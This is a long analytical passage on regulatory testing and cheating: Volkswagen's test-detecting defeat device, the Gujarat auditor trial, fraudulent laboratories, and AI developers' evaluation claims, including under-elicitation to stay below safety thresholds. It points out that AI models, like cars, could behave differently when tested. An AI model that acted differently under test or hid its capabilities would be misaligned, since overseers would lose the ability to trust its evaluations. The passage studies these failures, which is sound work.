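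The calculation fails because EPA's routine retests used the companies' own resistance figures, so they had almost no chance of exposing this error, whatever share of cars EPA retested. The real risk to the companies came from annoyed drivers and competitors. German thought that even a few coastdown checks would probably have prevented the problem. Nobody can test that, but it fits the theory, because ten unpredictable checks a year that could find the fault would deter companies more than 200 that couldn't.

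EPA made carmakers correct a label only twice between 2000 and the Hyundai and Kia case. At 150 to 200 vehicles retested a year, that is roughly one correction per thousand retests. Most carmakers may have been honest, but the low rate isn't evidence that their coastdown results were accurate, because the retests couldn't have exposed a false one.

More corrections followed, according to EPA's *Fuel Economy Label Updates*. An EPA audit of road resistance led BMW to lower its ratings for four versions of the Mini Cooper. Ford reported its own error, which had raised the combined rating of one Lincoln hybrid from 38 to 45 mpg. Ford may have come forward because the Hyundai and Kia case made detection seem more likely, but it also had other reasons to expect questions, since the magazine Consumer Reports had already measured only 38 mpg on the highway in a Ford hybrid that scored 47 in the official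 test.

### Changes to the penalties since 2025

The incentives for American carmakers have changed since then. In July 2025 Congress cut the penalty for missing the national fuel-economy standards to zero. Until then, a maker paid $17 per vehicle for each tenth of a mile per gallon its fleet fell short, according to Sidley's *Congress Eliminates Corporate Average Fuel Economy (CAFE) Penalties*. In February 2026 EPA also repealed its greenhouse gas standards for vehicles (SBA Office of Advocacy, *Office of Advocacy Applauds EPA’s Cost-Saving Decision on Vehicle Emissions Rules*, 2026).

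These changes affect both sides of the deterrence condition. Under the old rules, a maker whose fleet fell short could save $17 million by overstating the mileage of 100,000 cars by 1 mpg. That saving is gone, and so are the extra greenhouse gas credits a maker could gain. But EPA can no longer take credits away either, and it may struggle to win another $100 million penalty for similar conduct, because the 2014 case rested on the greenhouse gas standards.

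Window stickers still show each car's mileage, so exaggerating it can still win customers. Whether carmakers now have more or less reason to exaggerate depends on how much of the earlier gain came from sales and how much from the standards. The Hyundai and Kia settlement put a dollar value only on the credits, so it doesn't show the split.

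## When the tested item differs from the product in use

EPA can measure a car's emissions perfectly and still learn little about the cars people drive. A test result is representative if the tested item, and the way it behaves during the test, match the product in use. The match can fail in three ways:

- *A specially prepared sample.* The maker supplies a better item than the one it sells, as EPA's staff feared when disinfectant makers shipped their own samples.
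- *A change after approval.* The regulator tests the real product, but the maker later alters it or it wears out.
- *Different behavior under test.* The item is the real product, but it works differently while someone is testing it. A disinfectant can't do this, but a product that contains software can, whether it is a car or an AI model.

### Prepared samples and cars in use

EPA says it runs its yearly fuel-economy checks on pre-production cars that the makers provide. This gives makers a chance to prepare the cars. The European Court of Auditors' *The EU's response to the "dieselgate" scandal* (2019) lists how some carmakers prepared cars for Europe's old laboratory test. They adjusted the brakes, chose favorable tires and tire pressures, and disabled parts such as the alternator, which takes power from the engine to charge the battery.

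A regulator can avoid this problem by getting the product from someone other than the maker. EPA's audit of the Mini Cooper, for example, used production cars, and the highway rating of one version fell from 38 to 34 mpg. The drop doesn't show that BMW had prepared a special car, because production cars can differ from early ones for innocent reasons.

Cars also change with age, so US rules require emission controls to keep working for up to 120,000 miles, or 150,000 under newer standards. Since 2004, makers have had to test privately owned cars at about 10,000 and 50,000 miles and report the results, according to the EPA Office of Inspector General. If the cars fail, the maker must test more of them and may have to recall the model. EPA also tests some owners' cars itself, and publishes the makers' results in *Manufacturer-Run In-Use Testing Program Data for Light-Duty Vehicles*. Most of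 this evidence still comes from the makers, but they didn't build these cars for the test.

### How Volkswagen's cars passed

In 2006 Volkswagen was designing a diesel car for the United States, which was tightening its limit on nitrogen oxides (NOx), a group of pollutants. In its plea agreement with the U.S. Department of Justice, the company admitted that supervisors had realized they couldn't design a car that met the limit and also attracted enough buyers. So employees created a "defeat device", software that weakened the emission controls in normal driving.

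The software could recognize the official test because the test was predictable. The car stands on rollers while a driver follows a published schedule of speeds, which lasts 1,874 seconds in the main test. When the software recognized a standard schedule, it switched the car into a mode that met the limit. The rest of the time, the car emitted up to 40 times the NOx limit, according to EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*.

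Larger models cleaned their exhaust with a urea solution, and the software injected less of it on the road than in tests. The cars could then go longer between services and use a smaller urea tank, which left more room in the trunk. Some engineers objected to the software in 2006, but a supervisor decided to go ahead and told them, in substance, not to get caught.

In 2012, parts began to fail in customers' cars. Engineers suspected that the cars were staying in test mode on the road, which strained the exhaust system. They changed the software so that a car started in road mode and switched only when it detected a test. They also made it check the steering wheel to detect tests more reliably, because a car isn't steered when it is tested on rollers. During routine maintenance, Volkswagen installed the new version in cars that were already approved and sold, and told regulators that the update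 was an improvement.

EPA could not have caught this by repeating the official test in its laboratory. Even if it had tested without warning or borrowed a car from an owner, the software would still have detected the test's driving schedule.

### How road measurements exposed the difference

The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organization, paid West Virginia University to measure diesel cars on American roads. *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014) describes how the team fitted portable instruments to three cars and drove them on five routes in California. The routes covered a highway, three city centers and a mountain road. One car also made a trip of nearly 4,000 km between California and Washington State.

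The report didn't name the makers, but WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) identifies the two worst cars as Volkswagens. Both had also taken the official test at a California state laboratory:

| Car | NOx in the official test | NOx on the five road routes |
|---|---|---|
| First Volkswagen | About half the limit | 15 to 35 times the limit |
| Second Volkswagen | About 40% of the limit | 5 to 20 times the limit |
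| Third car | Not part of the laboratory tests | Within the limit, except about 10 times the limit on the mountain road |

The comparison is strong because the same two cars passed in the laboratory and failed on the road. The researchers had checked all three cars for fault codes. They also began each road test with a warm engine, which usually emits less than a cold one, so cold starts can't explain the excess emissions.

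But three cars are a small sample, and Thompson and colleagues warned against drawing conclusions about other vehicles. High emissions on the road don't prove cheating either. The third car also far exceeded the limit on the mountain road, and the second Volkswagen met it on flat stretches of highway at a steady 120 km/h.

Regulators needed about 18 more months to get an explanation. California and EPA ran their own tests and asked Volkswagen increasingly specific questions, and the company responded with innocent technical reasons and supposed fixes. EPA publicly accused Volkswagen on September 18, 2015.

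The road study was cheap, with an award of about $69,000, according to slides by Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016). Colorado already had even cheaper evidence from roadside sensors that measured the exhaust of passing cars. The sensors had recorded unusual emissions from Volkswagens before the study, according to the EPA Office of Inspector General, but only a later analysis revealed them.

Volkswagen agreed in January 2017 to pay a $2.8 billion criminal penalty and $1.5 billion in civil settlements, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*. Earlier settlements had come to $14.7 billion and $1 billion. The total, about $20 billion including the cost of dealing with the cars and the pollution, is roughly $34,000 for each of the 590,000 cars sold in the United States. A grand jury also indicted six executives and employees.

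Volkswagen said 11 million cars worldwide had the software. Yet by February 2019 no EU country had penalized a carmaker for breaking the vehicle-approval rules, according to the European Court of Auditors. Some had imposed penalties under other laws. In Germany, Volkswagen agreed to pay €1 billion to one state, and its subsidiary Audi agreed to pay €800 million to another.

### Unpredictable tests in the United States

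EPA had dealt with defeat devices before Volkswagen's software. In 1974 it caught Volkswagen failing to disclose two devices that altered the emission controls on about 25,000 cars, and in 1995 it brought a case against General Motors that involved 470,000 Cadillacs. EPA responded to such cases by requiring makers to disclose and justify any feature that changes how the emission controls work. It also increased the number of standard tests over the years from one to five, to cover more kinds of driving. Neither measure stopped Volkswagen, which didn't disclose its software and could read the schedules for the new tests too.

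A week after accusing Volkswagen, EPA told carmakers that it might test any car in any conditions a driver could reasonably meet. Its "special testing" includes variations on the standard driving schedules, new schedules and measurements on the road. In January 2017 the agency accused Fiat Chrysler of using an illegal defeat device in diesel Jeep Grand Cherokees and Ram trucks.

The Volkswagen investigation also found software that made some of the group's gasoline cars change gears differently during the test. EPA made the group correct the fuel economy labels, though no combined city and highway rating fell by more than 1 mpg.

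In 2018 the EPA Office of Inspector General concluded that EPA's controls now gave reasonable assurance of detecting fraud. The Fiat Chrysler case supports this, but nobody knows how many defeat devices the new tests miss. The office also found that EPA had no written procedures for special testing, which made the testing easier to drop when money was short. Staff numbers had stayed flat while applications increased. EPA agreed to write the procedures. The office suggested that EPA tell carmakers broadly what to expect without revealing its methods.

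### Road tests and checks on cars in use in the EU

European officials had less excuse to be surprised. The European Commission's own research center had reported in 2011 that cars emitted far more NOx on the road than in the laboratory. The Commission had already begun to develop a road test, and the scandal sped up that work.

New models now have to pass a drive in real traffic, on city streets, country roads and motorways, with portable instruments on board. Several other changes address cheating directly:

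- Makers have had to declare their emission-control strategies since May 2016, and an undeclared one is a breach of the rules.
- National authorities must check cars already in use, and their methods for finding defeat devices include surprise tests and modified road tests.
- The Commission can test cars itself, withdraw approvals and fine makers.
- Independent groups can run official tests too, although the cost may deter them.

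The road test seems to have made diesel cars much cleaner. Cars approved under the two previous sets of EU limits emitted on average about 800 and 450 milligrams of NOx per kilometer on the road. By November 2018, 463 types of diesel car had passed the road test while emitting no more than 168 milligrams per kilometer. Comparing these figures overstates the improvement somewhat, because the earlier ones are averages from the road and the later one comes from a test that excludes some harsh conditions. But carmakers could pass only by fitting better exhaust treatment, so much of the improvement is probably real.

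The test leaves out aggressive driving and temperatures below −7°C. A maker could design a car to pollute more under those conditions than it does in the test. The European Court of Auditors says that testing cars in use beyond the official conditions may address this risk, and non-governmental groups have called for such tests.

### The gap between laboratory and road since then

Most of the later evidence concerns carbon dioxide (CO₂), which European carmakers still measure in the laboratory to show that they meet their targets. From 2001 to 2016, the test was old and fixed, and carmakers had a growing reason to do well on it. Over that period, the official CO₂ emissions of new cars fell by 31%, but their emissions on the road fell by only about 9%.

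The EU introduced a more realistic laboratory test in 2017. Since 2021, it has also required new cars to carry fuel meters so that the European Commission can compare official figures with actual driving. The new test narrowed the gap between the two, but gasoline cars registered in 2021 still emitted 23.7% more CO₂ on the road than in the test, and diesels 18.1% more, according to Agence Europe's *CO2 emissions from cars around 20% higher in real-life conditions*. ICCT's *On the way to 'real-world' CO2 values?* (2026) used meter data from about 8 million cars and found a gap of about 20% for gasoline and diesel cars registered in 2023, as EVMagz reported.

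The gap may also be growing again. ICCT found that the difference between official figures and the fuel use German drivers reported rose from 8% in 2018 to 14% in 2022, according to Clean Energy Wire (2024). The gap would be expected to grow if makers were learning to fit their cars to the new test.

But the 2018 gap may have been artificially small. The Commission found that year that makers were declaring CO₂ figures about 4.5% higher on average than they had measured. The EU was going to base later targets on the declared figures, so inflating them would have made those targets easier to meet. Some of the gap's later growth may come from makers no longer having a reason to overstate their figures.

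The gap is much larger for plug-in hybrids. According to New Energy World, it grew from 265% for cars registered in 2021 to 400% for those registered in 2023. A 400% gap means that actual emissions are five times the official figure. The Next Web's *Plug-in hybrids emit six times their official rating* reports that the campaign group Transport and Environment put average emissions for 2024 cars at 145 grams per kilometer, against an official 24.

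A plug-in hybrid can run on its battery or its engine, and its official figure assumes that drivers will charge it far more often than they do. That assumption is enough to explain the gap between the official figure and actual use, without a defeat device. Data from the cars' fuel meters can correct the assumption, but surprise tests wouldn't. The EU corrected its formula in 2025 and plans another correction for 2027, but carmakers want the EU to cancel the second one.

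### More tests or different tests

A regulator that suspects cheating may want to test more often, but whether this helps depends on how the applicant is cheating:

| Problem | Repeat the official test on the maker's sample | Repeat it on items from shops or owners | Vary the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| The maker reports a false result | Helps | Helps | Helps if the false result is far off |
| The maker prepares a special sample | Doesn't help | Helps | Helps only if the preparation suits one test |
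| The product changes after approval | Doesn't help | Helps | Adds little, unless the change is fitted to the test |
| The product is fitted to the test | Doesn't help | Doesn't help | Helps |

If a maker invents a good result for a bad car, any honest repeat of the test can expose it, so a higher retest rate makes detection more likely. But repeating the test does not help if the car has software that recognizes it. A single different test may then be enough, because every car of that model has the same software. The West Virginia researchers found the problem by testing only three cars.

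An unannounced test stops a maker from preparing the sample, but it does not stop software that is always running from recognizing the test. To prevent that, the regulator has to keep the test procedure secret. Publishing ten alternative procedures would not work, because engineers could program the software for all ten.

### Are unpredictable tests fair?

Fixed tests exist for good reasons. Car buyers need figures they can compare, and the European Environment Agency lists comparable results as one purpose of the laboratory test. Traffic, hills and weather change the result on the road, so two identical cars could easily get different results there. On the long trip to Washington State, the second Volkswagen's NOx emissions averaged 0.26 grams per kilometer, with a standard deviation of 0.21. A maker might also fairly complain that it can't design a car to pass a test it has never seen.

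Regulators can answer most of this by keeping the fixed test for the official figure and for ranking cars, and using the varied test as a screen, where a bad result leads to questions and further tests before any penalty. Makers don't need to know which road EPA will use, because they already know the general rule: US law bans undisclosed features that weaken emission controls in normal driving.

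A regulator can also allow for measurement error. From January 2021 the EU let new diesel cars emit 43% more NOx in the road test than in the laboratory, because portable instruments are less accurate. The allowance protects honest makers, but it also lets cars pollute more. Volkswagen's cars would still have failed with such an allowance, because they emitted at least five times the US limit on the test routes.

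Varied tests are much worse at catching small exaggerations. Variations in ordinary traffic hide a difference of 1 mpg, so a regulator that wants to check a fuel-economy label that precisely still has to retest the car on laboratory rollers.

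## Who does the checking and who pays for it

The firm under review usually chooses the laboratory and pays it. Even a laboratory that tests the right product with a sound method can therefore report a false result to keep its customer.

Suppose the maker of the tick repellent can choose between a laboratory that failed three of the last ten repellents it tested and one that has never failed any. If the maker has doubts about its product, it will hire the second. The strict laboratory then loses business, even though nobody has offered a bribe. Price competition adds to the problem because a laboratory spends least when it reports a pass without running the test.

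The conflict of interest is stronger when the tester works for the firm, like the Boeing staff who approve designs on the FAA's behalf. It also arises when an AI developer hires an outside evaluator that it can choose not to hire again.

### Four remedies

Regulators can weaken the conflict in four main ways, each with its own weakness:

| Remedy | What it changes | How it can fail on its own |
|---|---|---|
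| Random assignment | The firm can't shop for a lenient tester | The firm can still bribe the tester or refuse to pay for bad news |
| Payment from a common pool | The fee no longer depends on pleasing the firm | The tester can keep the money and skip the work |
| Back-checks, in which someone else repeats a sample of the tester's measurements | False results can come to light | Nothing happens to a tester who gets them wrong |
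| Accreditation that the regulator can withdraw | A dishonest tester can lose its livelihood | Nobody checks the tester's work, so the threat is empty |

The regulator can pay testers from a common pool funded by fees on every firm, so taxpayers don't have to pay anything. The industry still bears the cost, but no single firm can withhold money from a tester who reports a bad result.

### The Gujarat trial

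The best evidence on these remedies comes from the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, factories there with a high potential to pollute have had to hire and pay a private auditor and submit a yearly audit. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state's pollution regulator to test a different arrangement in a two-year randomized trial (*Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

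The old system already included the fourth remedy. Auditors needed a certificate from the regulator, had to renew it every two years and could lose it for filing false reports. An audit firm could not work for the same factory for more than three years in a row. Yet regulators, auditors and factories all told the researchers that the audits were unreliable. A proper audit of a textile factory, the most common kind in the trial, cost roughly 40,000 rupees ($800). Factories paid about 24,000 rupees ($480) per audit on average, so many auditors can't have taken all the measurements they reported.

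The trial covered all 473 factories that needed one of these audits in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. The researchers put 233 of them, chosen at random, under new rules and left the other 240 under the old ones. The new rules had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees ($900), enough to cover the work and a small profit.
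- Staff from independent engineering colleges back-checked a random 20% of the auditors' readings. They came without warning, typically about ten days after the auditor.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how well their readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The colleges also visited some factories under the old rules, so the researchers could compare auditors' honesty in both groups. Under the old rules, auditors reported that 93% of factories met the limit for particles in boiler smoke, but in the back-checks only 41% did. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the back-check readings. An auditor who invents a reading has good reason to choose one in that range, because it passes without looking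 suspiciously low.

Across all air and water pollutants, 29% of readings under the old rules falsely showed that a factory met the limit. The new rules cut this by 23 percentage points, or about 80%.

Some of the gap between audits and back-checks could have arisen without dishonesty by the auditors. They arranged their visits in advance, so a factory could run its filters that day and switch them off before the surprise back-check. But auditors also made appointments at the factories under the new rules, where most of the gap disappeared. The old system's low prices and the cluster of readings just below the limit also suggest that auditors made up numbers.

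In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once. They reported more pollution where the new rules applied, so the improvement wasn't due to better auditors either.

The factories then became cleaner. About six months after the last audits, pollution at factories under the new rules was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the others (a standard deviation measures how widely the readings vary). For one common measure of organic waste in water, a fall of that size would be about 43 milligrams per liter. That is more than the legal limit of 30, which is possible because many factories were far above the limit.

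This result is less certain than the one on false reports. It depends partly on a few very dirty factories under the old rules, and it shrinks to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations if their most extreme readings count for less. Water pollution fell, but the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The share of readings within the limits barely rose, because the improvement came mostly from the dirtiest factories. That makes sense, because the regulator threatened to close factories or cut off their power in more than 70% of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where it exceeded the limit by less than half.

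### Which remedy did the work

The trial can't show how much each remedy contributed, because every factory under the new rules got all of them. To measure their effects separately, the researchers would have needed a group of factories for each remedy and for each important combination, and 473 factories were too few for that. Some remedies also make little sense alone. For example, if a factory can still choose its auditor, back-checks do little to stop auditors from building a reputation for leniency.

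From the first season, a year before accuracy affected their pay, auditors under the new rules reported more pollution than those under the old rules, so the other changes must have had some effect. When the bonus began, the pollution they reported rose by a further 0.26 standard deviations, with no similar rise under the old rules. The bonus therefore probably helped too, but this evidence is weaker than the main result, because anything else that changed for those factories at the same time could have contributed.

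The bonus alone wasn't large enough to make honest auditing more profitable than inventing the readings. Duflo and colleagues estimate that an auditor spent about 26,000 rupees to travel to a factory, take samples and analyze them. An auditor who invented the readings would have saved that money and lost at most 17,500 rupees in pay. Auditors presumably also worried about losing future work or their certificates, so the old threat of losing accreditation may have started to matter once somebody was checking.

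Duflo and colleagues tentatively put the cost of the new system at $1,300 per factory and the benefit of cleaner air and water at $7,300, but they warn that these numbers rest on strong assumptions. The trial also lasted only two years, and over a longer period the back-checkers might have begun to collude with the auditors. The auditors' fees came from money raised for the study, so the trial didn't test whether factories would accept a compulsory fee.

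The conflict of interest found in audits of Gujarat's textile factories also exists in other industries. Most credit rating agencies charge the companies they rate, and a few charge investors instead. Duflo and colleagues cite a study that compared one agency of each kind and found that their ratings of the same companies differed more when the agency that charged companies seemed to have more business at stake. In every audit market that Duflo and colleagues knew of in 2013, the audited firm hired its own auditor.

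### Energy Star and the gasoline alarm clock

Some programs don't require an outside tester. Energy Star is a US government label for products that use less energy than ordinary models, and for years it relied mostly on manufacturers' own claims. In 2009 GAO investigators set up four fake companies, with websites, rented mailboxes and cell phones, and applied for the label on 20 products that did not exist.

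Energy Star approved 15 fake products submitted by GAO investigators, according to GAO's *Energy Star Program* (2010). They included a gasoline-powered alarm clock the size of a small generator and an air cleaner whose picture showed a space heater with a feather duster stuck to it. Energy Star approved a computer monitor in 30 minutes. When officials thought a dehumidifier's efficiency looked too good, they asked the fake company to confirm the figure by e-mail, and it did.

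Only four of the 20 products needed a check by an independent body:

| | Approved | Rejected | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent check required (4 products) | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| No independent check required (16 products) | 14 | 0 | 2 |

Both rejections came from the small group with independent checks. Officials rejected a ventilating fan after they checked with the testing body that the investigators had named and learned that it had never tested the fan. But nobody checked with the laboratory that had supposedly tested the air cleaner. Requiring outside tests achieves little if the regulator doesn't confirm that they took place.

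Officials told GAO that the threat of prosecution for false statements helped keep companies honest. GAO pointed out that the application forms cited the wrong part of the US Code and some forms didn't mention the law.

GAO tested only the application process, so its results don't show how many real Energy Star products failed to meet the program's requirements. A real manufacturer also has more to lose than a fake one. Energy Star had some checks on products already on sale, but GAO didn't test those checks, and competitors sometimes reported each other.

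EPA already had a December 2009 plan to bring in independent testing, and GAO's report made the plan harder to delay. Since 2011, a product has been able to carry the label only after an EPA-recognized laboratory has tested it and an EPA-recognized certifier has reviewed the result. The certifiers must also retest a share of the approved models each year. The maker still chooses and pays both the laboratory and the certifier, so the new system relies on accreditation and back-checks rather than random assignment and the common pool. It also costs makers more, and some told GAO in 2011 that they were considering scaling back their participation for that reason.

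### PIP's breast implants

An outside certifier can also follow every formal step and miss a fraud. In the European Union, a company that wants to sell a medical device usually hires a certifier, often a private company, instead of applying to a government agency. These certifiers are called "notified bodies", and a national authority must approve them. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) hired the German certifier TÜV Rheinland for its breast implants.

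PIP filled many of its implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical gel described in its documents. Around 300,000 women in some 65 countries received PIP implants, not all of which contained the wrong gel. A British government review in 2012 found that PIP implants were two to six times as likely to rupture as other brands, but found no evidence that the gel was toxic.

TÜV Rheinland visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008, according to a 2017 judgment by the EU's Court of Justice. The certifier announced every visit in advance, never inspected PIP's business records and never ordered a test of the implants. PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, told police that staff hid the evidence before the certifier arrived. TÜV Rheinland might have caught them by visiting unannounced, or by comparing PIP's invoices for medical gel with the number of implants it sold.

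After surgeons reported that an unusual number of implants had ruptured in patients, inspectors from the French government's medicines agency went to the factory in March 2010. They found the unapproved gel, which exposed the fraud.

The Court of Justice ruled that notified bodies had no general duty under the old rules to make surprise visits, test devices or examine business records, but had to act if they saw evidence that a device might not meet the requirements. A French criminal court sentenced Mas to four years in prison in 2013. TÜV Rheinland has said that PIP deceived it too, but a Paris appeals court found TÜV Rheinland negligent in 2021.

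Before these rulings, in September 2013, the European Commission recommended that notified bodies audit each manufacturer unannounced at least once every three years, and more often for risky devices. The EU's 2017 regulation on medical devices, which has applied since May 2021, made unannounced audits compulsory but set the minimum at one every five years, on top of announced audits at least once a year. During an unannounced audit, the notified body has to test recently made devices or check how the factory makes them. As a general rule, no lead auditor may audit the same manufacturer for more than three years in a row.

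These duties address the weaknesses that PIP exploited, but one surprise visit every five years is a weak safeguard. A company that has just had one can guess that the next may be years away. The manufacturer also still chooses and pays its notified body, so a body that makes more surprise visits than the law requires may lose customers to one that doesn't.

### Copied data in medical device tests

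The United States keeps the decision on medical devices with the FDA, but private laboratories still produce much of the evidence. A company that makes, say, a surgical staple line typically hires a laboratory to test whether the material kills cells, irritates skin or harms animals. Companies of all sizes struggle to maintain the buildings, equipment and expertise for this work, according to Lenz and Mullen (2024), in *Bad Labs! Bad Labs?*

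In February 2024 the FDA warned device makers that a growing number of these laboratories were inventing results or copying them from other companies' tests. *Fraudulent and Unreliable Laboratory Testing Data in Premarket Submissions* (FDA, 2024) does not name the laboratories but says that many are in China and India. The FDA told device makers to check all outside results themselves before submitting them.

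In September 2024 the FDA sent warning letters to two laboratories in China, Mid-Link in Tianjin and SDWH in Suzhou, after inspecting them earlier that year. MedTech Dive reported that inspectors at Mid-Link found several animals that had supposedly gained exactly the same weight. The FDA's analysts also compared Mid-Link's reports with each other. In a February 2025 letter to the laboratory, the agency said that cell tests from different dates had identical or nearly identical results, and that different groups of guinea pigs had identical sets of starting weights.

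Mid-Link promised an investigation but didn't explain the matches, so the FDA decided to reject all data from the facility until Mid-Link fixed the problem. In May 2025 the agency announced that it was doing the same with SDWH, according to Bloomberg Law's *FDA’s Device Center Rejects Data From Two Facilities in China* (2025).

A third laboratory, CCIC Huatongwei, joined them in June 2026, after failing to satisfy the FDA with its answers to questions about its animal records. In one 13-week study, the handwritten daily observations for weeks 2 to 9 had identical pen strokes and signatures, which the FDA took as evidence of photocopying. The laboratory also had matching tissue results, which it blamed partly on a pathologist who had since resigned. In its letter, the FDA noted that some of the documents the laboratory sent in its defense came from SDWH, whose data the agency was already rejecting.

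Factories in Gujarat usually got the false reports they wanted, but a device maker in these cases may believe it has paid for a real test. When the FDA rejects the data, the maker has to repeat the work, which takes more time and money. By rejecting everything from a laboratory, the FDA gives all its customers a reason to care whether the laboratory is honest, which should make the cheapest offer less attractive.

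But device makers are badly placed to spot copying, because only the FDA sees every maker's reports. The agency admits that a maker may not be able to tell if a laboratory has copied data from an unrelated application, though it expects makers to notice obviously impossible results. Lenz and Mullen complain that the 2024 warning did little to help companies identify bad laboratories.

Accreditation didn't solve the problem either. The FDA runs a voluntary accreditation scheme for laboratories that test medical devices, but it told device makers that using an accredited laboratory was no substitute for checking the data. According to FDA's *ASCA-Accredited Testing Laboratories*, the agency had withdrawn accreditation from several laboratories by September 2025. It had found data integrity problems at some of them.

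The US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) has had similar trouble. In July 2026 it moved to withdraw its recognition of Shenzhen STS, a laboratory named in about 4,100 applications since 2017. The FCC said the laboratory had used duplicate data for at least 40 unrelated products, including a smartphone and a pair of earbuds, according to Mondaq's *FCC Launches First National Security Drone Revocation Proceeding, Separately Targets Test Lab* (2026). The laboratory blamed report templates that its staff had reused without editing.

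The problem also occurs outside China and at large firms. Eurofins, which has more than 65,000 employees, runs a laboratory in Horsham, Pennsylvania, that tests drugs and their ingredients for microbes. The company admitted that some analysts there had recorded test results selectively, according to BioSpace's *FDA issues warning over Eurofins’ selective recording that 'compromises' data*.

### Private or government testers

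Even after so many failures, the main argument against governments doing the testing themselves is that they lack the capacity. Energy Star covered more than 40,000 models from 2,400 manufacturers when GAO investigated it, far more than a laboratory the size of EPA's old one for disinfectants could test. Private laboratories can hire staff and buy equipment when demand rises, while a government laboratory has to wait for its next budget. That also makes private testing faster. And a laboratory that runs the same difficult animal test for dozens of companies may become better at it than an agency that runs it twice a year.

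Government testers don't need to please a customer, but they have other problems. Gujarat's high court introduced private audits because government inspections seemed to be failing. The EPA stopped testing disinfectants mainly to save money. Officials can also take bribes or grow too close to an industry.

The evidence for changing who hires and pays private testers is stronger than the evidence for replacing them. In the Gujarat trial, private auditors who reported falsely under one set of rules were much more honest under the other. This is only one trial, but the other cases are consistent with it, since the certifiers and laboratories that failed all worked for the companies whose products they checked.

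Random assignment has a drawback in complicated fields, where a tester may need months to understand a product. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year in such cases. The regulator could also draw from a short list of testers with the right skills, although a very short list would make it easier for a firm to build friendly relationships with all of them.

Some of this work is hard for a regulator to delegate. Only the regulator receives every company's data, so it is best placed to notice when the test data for two unrelated products describe the same guinea pigs. It also needs some staff who can run the tests themselves, so that when a back-check disagrees with the original result, they can work out whether the tester lied, made a mistake or got an unusual result by chance.

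## How AI developers' own results have held up under outside tests

When an outside test disagrees with an AI developer's result, the direction of the gap matters as much as its size. The maker of a tick repellent always wants a high score, but an AI developer sometimes gains from a low one, because a model that is good at dangerous tasks needs expensive safeguards that a weaker model doesn't.

### Three kinds of claims

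In an *ability claim*, a developer says that a model is very good at something useful, such as mathematics or programming. In a *below-threshold claim*, the developer says that a model's dangerous capability is below the level that would call for stronger safeguards. Developers mostly set these levels themselves, in published safety policies. In a *safeguard or conduct claim*, the developer says that the protections against misuse work, or that the model behaves well, for example by not cheating on tasks.

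| Claim | What the developer gains | What kind of test flatters the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Ability | Customers and investors | A generous one, with many attempts and a lot of computing power |
| Below-threshold | Cheaper safeguards and a faster release | A weak one, with few attempts and poor tools |
| Safeguard or conduct | Trust | A gentle one, with unskilled attackers or few temptations to misbehave |

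Suppose a developer has promised stronger safeguards for any model that solves half of a set of hacking tasks. Its new model solves 60% of them with good tools and several attempts, but only 40% with poor tools and one attempt. If the developer runs only the weaker test, it can truthfully report 40% and skip the safeguards. European carmakers had a similar incentive to skew their results in 2018, when overstating their CO₂ emissions would get them easier targets later.

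When a developer claims that a model falls below a threshold, the main thing to verify is elicitation, or how hard the developer tried to draw out the model's full ability. An auditor who compares a reported score of 40% with the developer's records will find that it is correct, but won't learn that a better test would have given 60%.

If an outside tester gets a model to do something the developer said it couldn't do, and the model didn't cheat, the developer's claim is wrong. But the claim isn't confirmed if the tester fails too, because the developer and the tester may both have tried too little.

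OpenAI accepts much of this. *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (OpenAI, 2026) calls avoidable under-elicitation "a measurement failure". It stresses the role of the *harness*, the software that gives a model its tools, keeps track of its progress and lets it recover from mistakes. A larger computing budget can also raise scores. In one of the AI Security Institute's hacking evaluations, going from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the word fragments that models process) improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at the highest budget. OpenAI recommends describing such a score as the result at that budget, not as the model's limit.

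### OpenAI's o3 on FrontierMath

The best-known gap between a developer's result and an outside one concerns a claim about a model's ability. In December 2024, OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had solved about 25% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems from the research institute Epoch AI. OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, and the model scored about 10% in Epoch's own test, as Gülen (2025) reported in *OpenAI’s o3 claimed 25%, independent test says “try 10”*.

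Part of the gap may come from a difference in the problems tested. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower* reports that Epoch pointed out that the earlier version of FrontierMath had 180 problems and the one it used had 290. But this can't explain the whole gap if the larger set included the smaller one. A model that solved 25% of the 180 problems solved 45, so it would still score 15.5% on the larger set even if it failed every new problem.

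The model had also changed. The ARC Prize Foundation, which had tested o3 before its release, said that the public version was a different model and that every released version used less computing power than the one the foundation had tested. An OpenAI employee said the company had optimized the released version for speed and everyday use. OpenAI's December results had also included a lower figure close to Epoch's.

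So the 25% was probably a true result for a model that customers couldn't buy. Carmakers do much the same when they test a specially prepared car, but here the preparation was mostly extra computing power, and OpenAI disclosed that the product had changed. Anyone who chose o3 because of the December figure still got a weaker model than they expected.

Epoch was not entirely independent either. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems that form the core of FrontierMath, and Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* concedes that the institute had not been clear enough about the relationship. OpenAI also owns the content, according to Crouse in *OpenAI’s o3*. Here the connection makes the lower score more believable, because Epoch published it even though it embarrassed the company that had paid for the test.

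### Low scores in 2025

For below-threshold claims, the worrying gap is the opposite one, in which an outsider gets a *higher* score than the developer. Stein-Perlman (2025), in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, found a clear example. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, has a set of AI research tasks called RE-Bench. Anthropic ran part of it on two of its models, and METR had already run the same part on the older one:

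| Model | Anthropic's score | METR's score |
|---|---|---|
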